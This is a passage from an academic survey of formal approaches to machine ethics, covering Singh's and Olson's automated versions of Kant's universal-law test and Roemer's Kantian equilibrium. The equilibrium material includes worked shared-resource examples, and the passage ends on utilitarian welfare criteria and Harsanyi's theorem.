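The symbol ◇ means that the agent can rationally believe what follows, and P means that what follows is physically possible. The formula in brackets describes a world in which the reasons apply to the agent, the agent acts on them, and everyone else to whom they apply does the same. The thief cannot rationally believe that such a world is possible.

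This depends on facts about shops, as Hooker and Kim accept. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that a machine might establish such facts by polling people on whether they could get away with theft if everyone tried it. The verdict then depends on whether the victim can fight back. If nobody guards a shared resource, an agent can get away with overuse however many others do the same. The plan would then fail the test only if overuse spoiled the resource so badly that taking more no longer served the agent's purpose.

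McDonald doubted that machines could judge what it is rational to believe, or could imagine a world in which everyone acts the same way. This doubt was about whether the systems of 2022 could apply the criterion, not about the criterion itself.

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) implements the universal-law test as a working program in Isabelle, software that searches for and checks proofs. Singh defines a maxim as a circumstance, an act and a goal, and adds the Formula of Universal Law as an axiom to an existing logic of obligation. A maxim is prohibited if it would no longer be effective once everyone adopted it.

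The program distinguishes lying from joking. Both involve saying something false, but only the liar's goal requires someone to believe it. Singh assumes that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody will believe it. Universal lying would therefore defeat the liar's goal, but universal joking would not defeat the joker's.

The program also permits lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is. Singh follows Korsgaard's argument that the murderer is hiding his intentions, so the maxim is actually to lie to a liar. According to a comment in the code, however, the assumptions about what the murderer believes are too weak to produce a prohibition, and the proof does not use them. The program permits the lie because it derives no prohibition, and it does not reproduce Korsgaard's reasoning.

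Singh tested the program for eight properties that a Kantian system should have, such as never producing contradictory obligations. The program passed all eight tests, Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation passed two, and the underlying logic without any Kantian axiom passed none. Singh used the tests while developing the program, so its perfect score is not independent evidence that the program is right.

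Singh's definition of "effective" also causes a problem in the pool example. It requires that the agent achieve its goal if it acts on the maxim and fail to achieve it otherwise. An agent that draws 3 to get some yield could also get some by drawing 2. Taken literally, the definition makes the maxim ineffective even if nobody else adopts it, so the program would have to prohibit it. Korsgaard's practical reading doesn't require that the agent fail otherwise.

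### Olson's logic

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) presents a logic that derives the contradiction from general principles about willing and causing. Olson, a computer scientist at the University of Iowa, wants machines to work out moral norms from ordinary facts, without a built-in list of rules such as "do not lie".

Olson writes a maxim as For(action, purpose). In the main example, Karli makes a false promise to repay Jan in order to have money to travel:

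For( Karli makes a false promise to Jan, Karli has travel money ).

Acting on a maxim means performing the action, willing the purpose and believing that the action is a cause of the purpose. A rational agent who wills something also wills everything that follows from it and does not will its opposite.

To turn the maxim into a law, the logic replaces the names in it with variables. It uses "every" for the agent and anyone or anything else named in the purpose, and "some" for anyone or anything named only in the action. Karli's maxim becomes "everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone". If Jan's name were not replaced, the law would have everyone making a false promise to Jan.

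A maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows when the agent wills both the maxim and its universal law, given the background facts. The proof about Karli uses three such facts:

- **B1.** Someone other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- **B2.** A promise to repay gets a person the money only if the one who receives the promise believes it.
- **B3.** People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

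The proof then runs as follows.

1. Karli wills the universal law.
2. By B1, another person wants travel money, and under the law this person makes a false promise. Karli wills whatever follows from what she wills, so she wills a world that contains a false promise.
3. By B3, nobody in that world believes promises to repay.
4. By B2, such promises do not get anyone travel money there.
5. This includes Karli's promise to Jan. Karli therefore wills that her promise not get her the money. Since her will is consistent, she does not will that it get her the money.
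6. Karli also wills her maxim, and acting on it means taking the promise to be a cause of having the money. She therefore does will that the promise get her the money.
7. This is a contradiction, so the maxim is impermissible.

Olson applies the same method to two other cases. In one, Karli murders a rival candidate to get a job and keep it securely. Somebody else wants to be hired over Karli, and under the universal law that person murders her, so murder does not give her a secure job. In the other, Karli never helps anyone so that she has more leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so under the law nobody helps anyone. Olson assumes that nobody can live without some help, so Karli has willed a world in which she is not alive, although she must be alive to will anything. Olson classifies this as a contradiction in the will, while the false promise and the murder are contradictions in conception.

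Including the purpose in the maxim lets the logic distinguish actions that look alike. If Karli cuts into Jan to kill her, the maxim fails. If Karli is a surgeon who cuts into Jan to save her life, with Jan's consent, the maxim passes, because surgery would still save lives if every surgeon did the same.

### Problems with the premises and the default

B3 is false in the real world, because some borrowers lie and lenders still believe other borrowers. Korsgaard observes that practices can survive occasional violations but not universal ones. Olson acknowledges the difficulty and plans to add "few" and "most" to the logic, which currently has only "every" and "some".

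B3 causes a more serious problem within the proof, because it makes the universal law unnecessary. Olson's premises imply that a single lie anywhere makes every promise worthless. Karli's own promise to Jan is false, so if she wills her maxim, she already wills a world that contains a false promise. By B3 nobody in that world believes promises, and by B2 hers will not get her the money. The contradiction therefore follows from the maxim and the background facts alone, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia stresses that for Kant the lying maxim does not contradict itself until one combines it with the universal law.

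A weaker premise would repair the proof: people believe promises to repay only if at least one person who wants the money does not lie to get it. If everyone who wants the money lies, nobody believes promises and the contradiction follows as before, but it does not follow if only Karli lies. Singh's assumption about falsehoods is similarly weak. The new premise doesn't settle whether people believe promises when nine out of ten borrowers lie, but the test only requires a result for the world in which all of them do. Olson's murder proof needs no such repair, because its universal law already implies that someone murders Karli.

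Olson also adds a default that any maxim that cannot be proved permissible in the logic is impermissible. To prove a maxim permissible, a machine has to show that no contradiction follows from it. Olson's logic includes first-order logic, for which no procedure can confirm in every case that a proof does not exist. A machine that runs out of time would have to treat the maxim as forbidden, which could stop harmless jobs on a busy server.

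Stopping is not always safe either. Olson defines an action as obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. Suppose a machine cannot show that drawing from the pool is permissible, or that refraining is. The default forbids both, and since each is the omission of the other, Olson's definition makes both obligatory.

The default doesn't protect against ignorance. A maxim is permissible when no contradiction follows from the known facts, so an agent that knows fewer facts will find fewer contradictions. An agent that doesn't know that extra jobs slow the server will find no contradiction in drawing 4 units. Although the rule forbids too much when computation is slow, it permits too much when an agent lacks relevant facts, as an agent that shares a resource with strangers often will.

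### How to describe a maxim

Olson's proofs take the maxim as given, which Olson calls a "sincere limitation". Someone could truthfully describe Karli's murder of Jan as destroying a collection of cells, and a maxim worded that way might pass the universal-law test. Bagnoli (2021), in *The Practical Significance of Kant's Categorical Imperative*, reports an overwhelming consensus that the Formula of Universal Law fails as a procedure for deciding which actions are permissible. The difficulty of describing maxims is one of the main reasons for doubt.

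An agent could pass the universal-law test by tailoring its maxim. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." Few people are called John Doe, so lenders would go on believing promises even if all of them lied. Singh's program doesn't reject such maxims, because it rejects only those whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as eating breakfast, when one eats breakfast, in order to eat breakfast.

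Hooker and Kim reply that an action plan must be as general as the agent's real reasons. They imagine an ambulance driver who is late for a meeting with the boss and uses the siren to get through heavy traffic. A plan to use the siren only in that situation might pass the test, because the situation is rare. But the driver would also use the siren when late to collect the children from day care, so the real reason is that it is important to be on time. If all ambulance drivers used their sirens whenever it was important to be on time, the city would crack down on them.

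This is a good reply for people, and in one way it is even better for software, since an engineer can change the name or the appointment in the input and see whether the agent acts differently. But a program may contain a line that gives agent number 7 priority on the server, which makes the number one of its actual conditions. Hooker and Kim's view that the human programmer is the agent helps here. The programmer presumably chose number 7 because it is their own agent. If every programmer gave their own agent priority, no agent would have priority.

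Olson deals with tailoring by leaving circumstances out of maxims and replacing names with variables, so John Doe's name makes no difference. But the logic then cannot express conditional policies such as "run large jobs when the server is idle", which agents need when they share resources. An agent can also still choose a purpose so specific that nobody else has it. Olson answers that an agent can never be certain that nobody shares its purpose, but this makes the test depend on whether another agent might share the purpose rather than whether one does.

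The opposite problem is that harmless policies can fail the test. Suppose an agent avoids delays by running its jobs at 3 a.m., when no other agent is using the server. This helps everyone, but if all the agents did it, the server would be busy at 3 a.m. and the jobs would be late. A defender of the test can reply that the hour is incidental. If the agent would switch to 4 a.m. when 3 a.m. became busy, its maxim is to use the server at the quietest time. If everyone did this, the load would spread over the day, and the maxim would pass. This reply depends on how the agents choose the hour, though. If they all relied on yesterday's figures, they would all move to the same hour.

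Singh mentions a similar case, the maxim "When I am a man, I will marry a man." It seems to fail, because if all men did so, people would stop having children. Kantians usually answer that the man's actual maxim is to marry the person he loves, which passes. To see that this is the better description, one has to know that people generally marry for love, a fact the logic does not supply.

O'Neill and Barbara Herman offer more general answers. O'Neill treats a maxim as the underlying principle that guides an agent's more specific intentions. On this view, "send 40 requests at noon" is only a detail of carrying out a maxim, and the test should apply to whatever policy explains both this choice and the agent's other choices. Herman argues that people need some moral knowledge, which she calls "rules of moral salience", before they can state a maxim properly. They learn from their upbringing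 that it matters morally whether an action is a killing or a deception, and they describe their maxims accordingly.

O'Neill's answer works against John Doe if someone can find out the agent's underlying policy, but it does not fully settle how general that policy should be. Herman's answer explains why "destroying a collection of cells" is the wrong description of a murder, but it reintroduces the moral knowledge that Olson hoped machines could do without. Olson accepts that the logic reduces the need for human moral intuition but may not remove it. Sebti (2025), in *Calculation of the Categorical Imperative in a Multi-Agent Environment*, makes the dependence on moral knowledge explicit by requiring that a maxim both generalise without contradiction and adhere to universal moral principles.

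Better descriptions help less when a bad policy passes the test. McDonald notes that Hooker and Kim check only whether a universal practice is possible, so a policy of ignoring people in need passes. Olson adds a test for contradictions in the will, which rules out that policy. McDonald's "Veer" example is harder. Everyone owns a self-driving car and agrees that, when a crash is unavoidable, the car may swerve into pedestrians if they are fewer than the people inside. The policy still protects passengers when everyone adopts it. It also saves more people than it kills, so a typical person, who is sometimes a passenger and sometimes a pedestrian, may well be safer under it. McDonald still thinks the policy is wrong because it uses the pedestrians merely as a means, and recommends Kant's Formula of Humanity, which forbids this. McDonald admits that nobody yet knows how to program a machine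 to recognise such treatment.

In the pool, an agent's maxim might be to draw half of what the others leave, in order to get as much as it can given their draws. This maxim is general, applies to every agent alike, and accurately describes what a self-interested agent does. If all three agents act on it, they end up at the Nash equilibrium. Each agent achieves its purpose there, so the practical reading permits the policy that leads to the tragedy of the commons.

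## Kantian equilibrium in game theory

John Roemer, an economist at Yale University, avoids the tragedy of the commons by changing how agents choose a strategy. Roemer (2018) contrasts Nash players, who choose the strategy that serves them best given what the others are doing, with Kantian players, who choose the single strategy they would most like everyone to play. Both kinds of player can be entirely self-interested.

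Economists usually explain cooperation as the Nash equilibrium of a game with several rounds, in which agents punish those who take too much. In *How we cooperate … perhaps*, Roemer (2015) objects that punishing others leaves the punisher worse off. A self-interested agent won't punish anyone in the last round, because no later round remains in which others could punish it for failing to. Agents in the round before can foresee this, so they won't punish either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A game without a last round avoids the problem, but Roemer compares that explanation to the epicycles in Ptolemy's astronomy. He prefers to keep the agents' preferences as they are and change how the agents choose.

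### The best common action

Suppose that all agents have the same actions available, and write Vᵢ for agent i's payoff. A simple Kantian equilibrium is an action x* that every agent i would choose for all of them:

Vᵢ(x*, …, x*) ≥ Vᵢ(x, …, x) for every available x.

If all three agents in the pool draw x, each gets x(12 − 3x). This payoff is highest at x = 2, where its derivative, 12 − 6x, is zero. Each agent would therefore prefer that all three draw 2, which gives each of them 12. They agree because they are identical. Agents that differ usually disagree about the best common action, and then no simple Kantian equilibrium exists.

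As a permission criterion, Roemer's test is much stricter than the maxim test. It permits only a draw of 2, so it forbids a draw of 1, although that would leave more for the others. A designer who only wants to prevent overuse could treat 2 as an upper limit, but that would be an addition to the test.

The best common action can also be a poor one. Suppose two delivery robots meet on a narrow pavement. If one goes while the other waits, the first gets 1 and the second gets 0.5. If both go or both wait, they get nothing, so their best common action is for each to toss a coin. If each goes with probability p, each can expect 1.5 × p(1 − p), which is at most 0.375, when p = 0.5. Both would do better if the northbound robot always went first. Roemer finds the same weakness in the battle of the sexes, a game in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments.

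*Peer-to-Peer Network* (Mane and Ratnaparkhi, 2023) applies the simple version of Kantian equilibrium to file sharing between computers that meet only once. A self-interested peer downloads without uploading, whereas a Kantian peer considers what would happen if both did the same. Roemer's analysis of a game with the same payoffs shows that the best common policy isn't always to share every time. Suppose both peers get 0 if they share and −0.2 if neither does, while a peer that takes without sharing gets 1 and its partner gets −0.5. The best common policy is then to share with probability 9/14, which gives each peer an expected payoff of about 0.09 because the occasional gain from taking without sharing outweighs the occasional losses.

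### Scaling every action by one factor

*Kantian Equilibrium* (Roemer, 2010) introduced the multiplicative version, which can also deal with agents that differ. A set of actions is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if no agent would like all agents to multiply their actions by the same factor. A fisher who wants to fish 10% longer should do so only if he would like everyone to fish 10% longer.

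In symbols, the factor r = 1 must maximise Vᵢ(rx₁, …, rxₙ) for every agent i. When every action is positive and the payoffs are smooth, this requires

x₁ ∂Vᵢ/∂x₁ + … + xₙ ∂Vᵢ/∂xₙ = 0 for every i.

Each term is the effect on agent i of a small proportional increase in one agent's action. When the condition holds, these effects sum to zero, so a small proportional increase by everyone neither helps nor harms agent i.

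In the pool, scaling all draws by r gives agent i a yield of rxᵢ(12 − rX). The derivative at r = 1 is xᵢ(12 − 2X), which is zero for every agent with a positive draw only if X = 6. The yield is concave in r, so r = 1 then maximizes it. This condition depends only on the total draw, so the test determines how much the agents use but not how they divide it. Draws of 2, 2 and 2 pass, as do draws of 1, 2 and 3, or of 0.5, 0.5 and 5.

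### Why the outcome is efficient

An externality is an effect of one agent's action on another agent's payoff. In the pool, every externality is negative, because drawing more reduces the others' yields. When people contribute to a flood wall, every externality is positive. Roemer proved that if the externalities are all negative or all positive, any multiplicative Kantian equilibrium in which every agent's action is greater than zero is Pareto efficient.

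Suppose externalities are negative and someone proposes a different set of draws. Let r be the lowest ratio of new draw to old draw for any agent. If everyone instead scaled their old draws by r, the agent with that ratio would draw the same amount as under the proposal, and the others would draw no more than under the proposal, so this agent would do at least as well. But in a Kantian equilibrium no agent gains when everyone scales their draws by the same factor, so the proposal cannot make this agent better off. It makes the agent worse off unless it scales every draw by r, which by the definition of the equilibrium benefits nobody.

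For example, suppose three agents draw 2 each and the proposed alternative is 1.5, 2 and 2. The agent that cuts back would get 1.5 × 6.5 = 9.75. If everyone cut back to 1.5, it would get 1.5 × 7.5 = 11.25, still less than the 12 it gets now. With positive externalities, the same argument applies to the agent with the largest proportional increase in its action.

The theorem does not cover the two robots on the pavement because the externalities between them can be helpful or harmful. One robot's decision to go helps the other if the other waits, but blocks it if both go. The theorem also requires positive actions, because multiplying zero by any factor leaves it unchanged. If three people contribute nothing to a flood wall, that outcome therefore passes the test even if all of them would be better off with a wall.

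### Who gets the units

Roemer also defines an additive Kantian equilibrium, in which no agent would like everyone to add the same amount to their actions or subtract it from them. In the pool, adding r to every draw gives agent i a yield of (xᵢ + r)(12 − X − 3r). The derivative at r = 0 is 12 − X − 3xᵢ, which must be zero for every agent, so the draws are all equal to 2. With draws of 1, 2 and 3, the agent drawing 1 would like everyone to draw half a unit more, and the agent drawing 3 would like everyone to draw half a unit less.

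| Draws | Yields | Multiplicative test | Additive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 9, 9, 9 | Fails | Fails |
| 2, 2, 2 | 12, 12, 12 | Passes | Passes |
| 1, 2, 3 | 6, 12, 18 | Passes | Fails |
| 0.5, 0.5, 5 | 3, 3, 30 | Passes | Fails |

Roemer's 2015 survey states that the simple, multiplicative and additive versions coincide whenever the game treats all players alike. The pool is a counterexample, since draws of 1, 2 and 3 pass only the multiplicative test. The claim holds when restricted to outcomes in which all agents act alike.

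Roemer recommends different versions for different ways of sharing the proceeds. When fishers each keep their own catch, the multiplicative version leads to the efficient amount of work. When hunters divide the game equally, they are tempted to do too little, and the additive version works. Under that version, a hunter should take a two-hour nap only if he would like every hunter to take one. Roemer admits seeing no interesting moral connection between the sharing rule and the version that suits it. He also notes that the multiplicative version rests on the assumption that a fisher with a faster boat is entitled to the advantage it brings.

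Kordonis (2016), in *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation*, objects that Roemer's equilibrium depends on the status quo. For example, if agents in the pool that draw 2, 2 and 4 all cut back by a quarter, the third still draws twice as much as each of the others. Kordonis adds that some efficient outcomes are deeply unjust, and that a badly disadvantaged player has little reason to cooperate. In the pool, an agent is in this position if it gets fewer than 1.5 units when the total is 6. Each unit is then worth 6, so the agent gets less than the 9 it would have had if nobody had reasoned like a Kantian.

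### Homo moralis

Agents can also be partly Kantian. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, in a 2013 article on the evolution of preferences, describe an agent they call *homo moralis*. It gives some weight to the payoff it actually gets and some to the payoff it would get if others acted as it does. Write k for the second weight, between 0 and 1, and t for what the other two agents in the pool draw between them. An agent that draws x then maximises

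(1 − k) × x(12 − t − x) + k × x(12 − 3x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 − k)(12 − t − 2x) + k(12 − 6x) = 0.

If all three agents have the same k, they draw the same amount, so t = 2x. The equation then simplifies to 12 − 4x − 2kx = 0, and each agent draws

x = 6/(2 + k).

With k = 0, each agent draws the Nash amount of 3, and with k = 1 the Kantian amount of 2. With k = ½, each agent draws 2.4 and gets 2.4 × 4.8 = 11.52. Payoffs rise fastest as k first increases from 0, so agents that are only half moral secure 84% of the possible improvement from 9 to 12.

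Kordonis models partial cooperation differently. Each agent imagines that a fraction α of the others will do whatever it does, and takes the actions of the rest as given. In Kordonis's fishing example, with a very large number of fishers, each fisher chooses an effort of 1/(3 + α). In the pool, this model gives the same draw as *homo moralis* with k = α, because an agent's yield falls linearly as the others draw more.

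Kordonis concludes that partly Kantian fishers do better than partly altruistic ones, but the apparent advantage comes from how Kordonis scales the altruist's concern for others. At α = ½, the Kantian's effort is about 0.286 and the altruist's is 0.3, while the best common effort is 0.25. This altruist gives every other fisher's costs only a third of the weight it gives its own. If it gave them half the weight, it would also choose about 0.286.

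In the pool, an altruist that gives weight 1 to its own yield and weight w to each of the others' draws 6/(2 + w) when all three agents are alike. Someone who saw only the final draws could not tell whether the agents were altruists or *homo moralis*.

A fully Kantian agent and a full altruist behave differently when the others change their draws. The Kantian, with k = 1, draws 2 whatever the others draw. The altruist, with w = 1, draws 6 − t, which keeps the total at 6 as long as the others draw no more than that. It draws 4 if the others draw 1 each, and nothing if they draw 3 each. This supports Roemer's insistence that cooperation and altruism are separate, although they produce the same outcome when everyone is alike.

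### What counts as doing the same

A Nash equilibrium does not depend on how one measures the actions. If each speed corresponds to one journey time, an agent that cannot gain by changing its speed cannot gain by changing its journey time either. Kantian equilibria can depend on the measure, because a 10% increase in everyone's speed is a different change from a 10% increase in everyone's journey time.

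*The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) summarises an exchange between Sher and Roemer that began with Sher's *Normative Aspects of Kantian Equilibrium* (2020). Sher argues that Roemer's theory needs a morally privileged way of measuring actions, which the agents' preferences alone cannot supply. Roemer accepts that the way actions are described matters but does not regard this as only a defect. In his view, cooperation requires people to recognise in what respect their situations are alike, so the description is part of the theory's moral content.

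Sloev and Lianos show what is at stake with two countries that reduce their emissions. Country i achieves a physical reduction qᵢ by spending Cᵢ, where

Cᵢ = kᵢ(e^qᵢ − 1), with k₁ = 1/5 and k₂ = 1/2.

Reductions cost country 1 less than country 2. Each country's payoff is the total reduction by both countries minus its own spending. "Doing one's part" could mean scaling the physical reductions or scaling the spending.

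| Equilibrium | Reductions | Spending | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1.609, 0.693 | 0.800, 0.500 | 1.503, 1.803 |
| Kantian, scaling reductions | 2.154, 1.560 | 1.524, 1.881 | 2.190, 1.834 |
| Kantian, scaling spending | 2.231, 1.464 | 1.661, 1.661 | 2.033, 2.033 |

If both countries spend 1% more, they get the same extra reduction. Both can be content with the present level only if the extra 1% costs them the same amount, so they must spend equally. When they scale reductions instead, an extra 1% must raise both countries' costs equally, which leads the country with expensive reductions to spend more.

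Both Kantian outcomes improve on the Nash equilibrium for both countries. Scaling reductions gives country 1 a gain of 0.687 and country 2 a gain of 0.031, while scaling spending gives them 0.530 and 0.230. Country 1 therefore has reason to describe the choice in terms of reductions and country 2 in terms of spending, though both descriptions sound fair.

Sloev and Lianos also derive how a change of measure affects the equilibrium. If agent j measures its action as z = fⱼ(xⱼ), where fⱼ is smooth and increasing and fⱼ(0) = 0, then fⱼ(xⱼ)/fⱼ′(xⱼ) replaces the weight xⱼ in the equilibrium condition. The equilibrium stays the same if all agents measure their actions by their squares. Doubling an action then quadruples its measure, but proportional scaling still moves along the same path. The equilibrium also stays the same when identical agents act alike and use the same measure, so examples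 with identical agents tend to hide the problem.

The pool nevertheless gives a simple illustration if the agents start with allotments and treat their actions as giving up units rather than drawing them. Suppose agent i has an allotment of aᵢ units, and the allotments add up to 12. An agent that gives up zᵢ draws aᵢ − zᵢ, and each unit drawn is worth Z, the total given up. Scaling all the sacrifices by r gives agent i a yield of (aᵢ − rzᵢ) × rZ, which is highest at r = 1 only if zᵢ is half of aᵢ. Allotments of 4 each therefore lead to draws of 2 each, and allotments of 6, 3 and 3 lead to draws of 3, 1.5 and 1.5. The total drawn is still 6, but there is now only one acceptable division, and it is proportional to the allotments. As with Kant's theory of property, the agents need to know who owns what before they can use the test to work out what each may take.

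Grillo (2026) suggests that strategies count as the same when they divide the surplus equally. Sameness then depends on consequences, so relabelling actions no longer matters. The drawback, as Grillo notes, is that this requires comparing payoffs between agents. That is not a problem in the pool, but it is difficult for agents with unrelated objectives.

### Reaching any efficient outcome

Because the description affects the result, someone who controls the description can choose the result. Sloev and Lianos (2026) prove in *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* that, when payoffs are concave and externalities all run in the same direction, any efficient outcome in which every agent's action is positive can be made a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium. The method is to set a suitable lower bound for each agent and scale only the part of the action above it.

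The proof for two agents uses a graph with one agent's action on each axis. An indifference curve joins outcomes that an agent values equally. At an efficient outcome, the two agents' indifference curves touch and share a tangent line, and a small move along that line leaves both payoffs almost unchanged. Scaling both actions by a common factor moves the outcome along the line that joins it to the origin. If the tangent passes through the origin, neither agent wants a small rescaling, and concavity ensures that neither wants a large one. If the tangent misses the origin, one can pick a point on it where both actions are smaller than at the efficient outcome and measure all actions from there. The coordinates of that point are the lower bounds.

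In the example of the two countries, a planner who wants the largest possible sum of payoffs needs reductions of about 2.303 by country 1 and 1.386 by country 2, which give payoffs of 1.889 and 2.189. At this outcome, one more unit of reduction costs the country making it 2 units of payoff and benefits each country by 1. A country thus loses 1 from its own extra unit and gains 1 from the other's, so equal extra reductions leave its payoff unchanged. The planner can subtract 1.386 from both reductions to get lower bounds of 0.916 and 0. Both countries then reduce by the same 1.386 above their bounds, and neither wants both to scale that amount up or down. Country 1 now does worse than country 2, although it did better when the countries scaled their reductions from zero.

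For more than two agents, Sloev and Lianos state that each agent's payoff responds in the same direction to every agent's action, including its own. This cannot be true at an efficient outcome, because an agent could then help itself and everyone else by changing its action. The theorem still holds, because the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices, gives a suitable direction when an agent's effect on itself is opposite to its effect on others.

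Sloev and Lianos see the result as an advantage, since a society can rely on Kantian reasoning for efficiency and choose the lower bounds according to its idea of fairness. The result also means that the multiplicative test puts almost no limit on how unequal an efficient outcome may be. Whoever chooses the bounds must justify the choice on grounds outside the test. In *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (2026), Sloev and Lianos show that the starting point for scaling also affects whether Nash players can exploit Kantian ones.

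### Barriers between unequal agents

Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality*, ask whether unequal agents would agree to become Kantian. They assume that the agents would keep such an agreement. In their model, two agents have different endowments of a private good. Each contributes part of its endowment to a public good and consumes the rest. An agent's utility is ln B + ln c, where B is the total contribution and c is the agent's own consumption.

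In this model, consuming is like drawing from a shared pool, except that no agent can draw more than its endowment. Ranking outcomes by ln B + ln c is the same as ranking them by c × B, and B is the sum of the endowments minus everything the agents consume. Suppose there are two agents, the poorer with an endowment of 5 and the richer with 7. They then share a pool of 12.

| Arrangement | Poorer agent's c × B | Richer agent's c × B |
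|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Kantian, scaling contributions | 2.5 × 6 = 15 | 3.5 × 6 = 21 |
| Kantian, scaling consumption, equal division | 3 × 6 = 18 | 3 × 6 = 18 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the poorer agent contributes 1 and the richer one contributes 3, so they consume the same amount. If they scale contributions, each contributes half its endowment. The richer agent gains, but the poorer one loses and would refuse to take part. Sloev and Lianos calculate that the poorer agent benefits only if the richer agent's endowment is less than 5/4 of its own. This fairly low threshold is the first barrier to cooperation they identify.

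The richer agent can remove it by first giving the poorer agent 0.5. The endowments become 5.5 and 6.5, and scaling contributions gives payoffs of 16.5 and 19.5. Both agents do better than in the Nash equilibrium, which stays the same because the agents adjust their contributions to offset the gift.

The agents also disagree about what to scale. The poorer agent prefers to scale consumption and divide it equally, which gives it 18 instead of 15, but the richer one prefers the alternative, which gives it 21 instead of 18. Sloev and Lianos describe this as a conflict between solidarity in burdens and solidarity in outcomes. If the agents decide to scale consumption, they must still agree on how to divide it, because any division of the 6 units passes the test as long as neither agent consumes more than its endowment. For example, if the poorer agent got 2 and the richer one got 4, the results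 would be 12 and 24.

Expectations could connect these problems. An agent that fears a deadlock over the division may settle for scaling contributions, even though scaling consumption could lead to a fairer result. The poorer agent may foresee this and refuse to cooperate. Sloev and Lianos offer this sequence as an interpretation and have not modelled it formally. The exact threshold of 5/4 depends on their utility function and on there being only two agents.

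### Whether this is Kant's idea

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees observe in *Kantian Kantian Optimization* (2020) that Roemer's theory prescribes actions, whereas Kant's categorical imperative prescribes the maxims an agent should act on. In *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier* (2020), Roemer presumes that they are right.

A maxim can include conditions, so two robots that meet on a pavement can both follow the policy "go first if northbound, otherwise wait". If every robot followed it, they would pass each other without trouble. A test that compares only common actions cannot yield this solution, because one robot has to go while the other waits. Kordonis therefore interprets a maxim as a strategy that specifies an action for each situation an agent might be in. Roemer's test also disregards purposes. A draw of 3 gets the same result whatever the agent wants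 the units for, which makes the test easier for an operator to apply than the maxim test.

A second difference is the reason for choosing a universal law. Roemer's agent looks for the law that would give it the highest payoff, so it compares outcomes, as Mill thought Kant was doing. Like the Golden Rule, Roemer's test depends on what the agent wants. For example, a user who wanted the server idle would most like everyone to draw nothing.

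*Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) calls the connection with Kant "quite loose" and mentions rule utilitarianism as another interpretation. Rule utilitarians choose the rule whose general adoption would have the best overall consequences. The agents in the pool are identical, so the rule that is best for one is also best for the group. When agents differ, the two approaches give different results. Neither of the Kantian outcomes for the two countries has the largest total payoff.

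In his 2015 survey, Roemer describes the motive as self-interest. People who are "in the same boat" see that cooperation will make them better off, and they need not care about each other. But self-interest alone does not explain why an agent in the pool would draw 2, because an agent that expects the others to draw 2 can get 16 by drawing 4. Roemer replies that most people behave like Kantians only when they trust that many others will do the same. Trust removes the fear of being the only one who holds back, but an agent still gains most from overdrawing when it is sure that the others won't.

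The agent must therefore have something more than self-interest to keep it to the common action. Roemer partly accepts this, writing that cooperation may require a sense of fairness, which he attributes to how people choose rather than to what they want. In 2020 he acknowledged that he had been ambiguous about whether Kantian optimisation was rational or moral. The question matters less for software than for people, because a designer can program an agent to look for the best common action without giving it a reason to. Samoylenko tries a version of this by prompting language models with Kantian instructions.

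## Welfare criteria and the mechanisms that put them into practice

Welfare criteria directly compare the yields of different limits, whereas Kant's coexistence test cannot by itself justify choosing a limit of 2 units over a limit of 4. The best-known welfare criterion is act utilitarianism, which judges each action separately, unlike rule utilitarianism. It permits an action only if no alternative open to the agent would produce more total welfare, the sum of everyone's payoffs.

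In the pool example, the sum of the yields is X × (12 − X), where X is the total draw, and it is highest when X is 6. If two agents draw 2 each, the third must also draw 2, but if they draw 1 each, the third must draw 4. In the second case, a draw of 3 would be wrong, because the sum would be 35 instead of 36. An agent can therefore violate the criterion by drawing too little as well as too much, and cannot apply it without knowing what the others draw. Any division of the 6 units among the three agents satisfies the criterion.

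### Harsanyi's argument for adding payoffs

It is not obvious why welfare should be a sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, note that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted. The economist John Harsanyi supplied an argument for it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The argument concerns prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version it has three premises:

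1. Each individual's evaluation of prospects follows expected utility theory. Outcomes have utility numbers, and a prospect is better for the individual exactly when its expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by probability, is higher.
2. The moral evaluation of prospects also follows expected utility theory.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally. If it is also better for someone, it is morally better. This is the ex-ante Pareto principle.

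The conclusion is that moral value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. To see why, take two agents, A and B, and give each agent's best outcome a utility of 1 and its worst a utility of 0. Moral utility is 1 when both get their best outcome and 0 when both get their worst. Let m be the moral utility of an outcome worth a to A and b to B.

1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives A something worth a and B something worth b, and tails gives both their worst. In the second, heads gives A its a and B its worst, and tails gives B its b and A its worst.
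2. Each agent faces the same chances in both tosses, so by the Pareto principle the two tosses are morally equal.
3. The first toss has a moral utility of m/2, because tails counts as 0.
4. Let w be the moral utility of A getting its best while B gets its worst. For A, something worth a is as good as a probability a of its best outcome and otherwise its worst. B gets its worst in either case, so by the Pareto principle the outcome in which only A benefits has a moral utility of aw. If v is the moral utility of B getting its best while A gets its worst, the outcome in which only B benefits has a moral utility of bv.
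5. The second toss is therefore worth (aw + bv)/2, which gives m = aw + bv.

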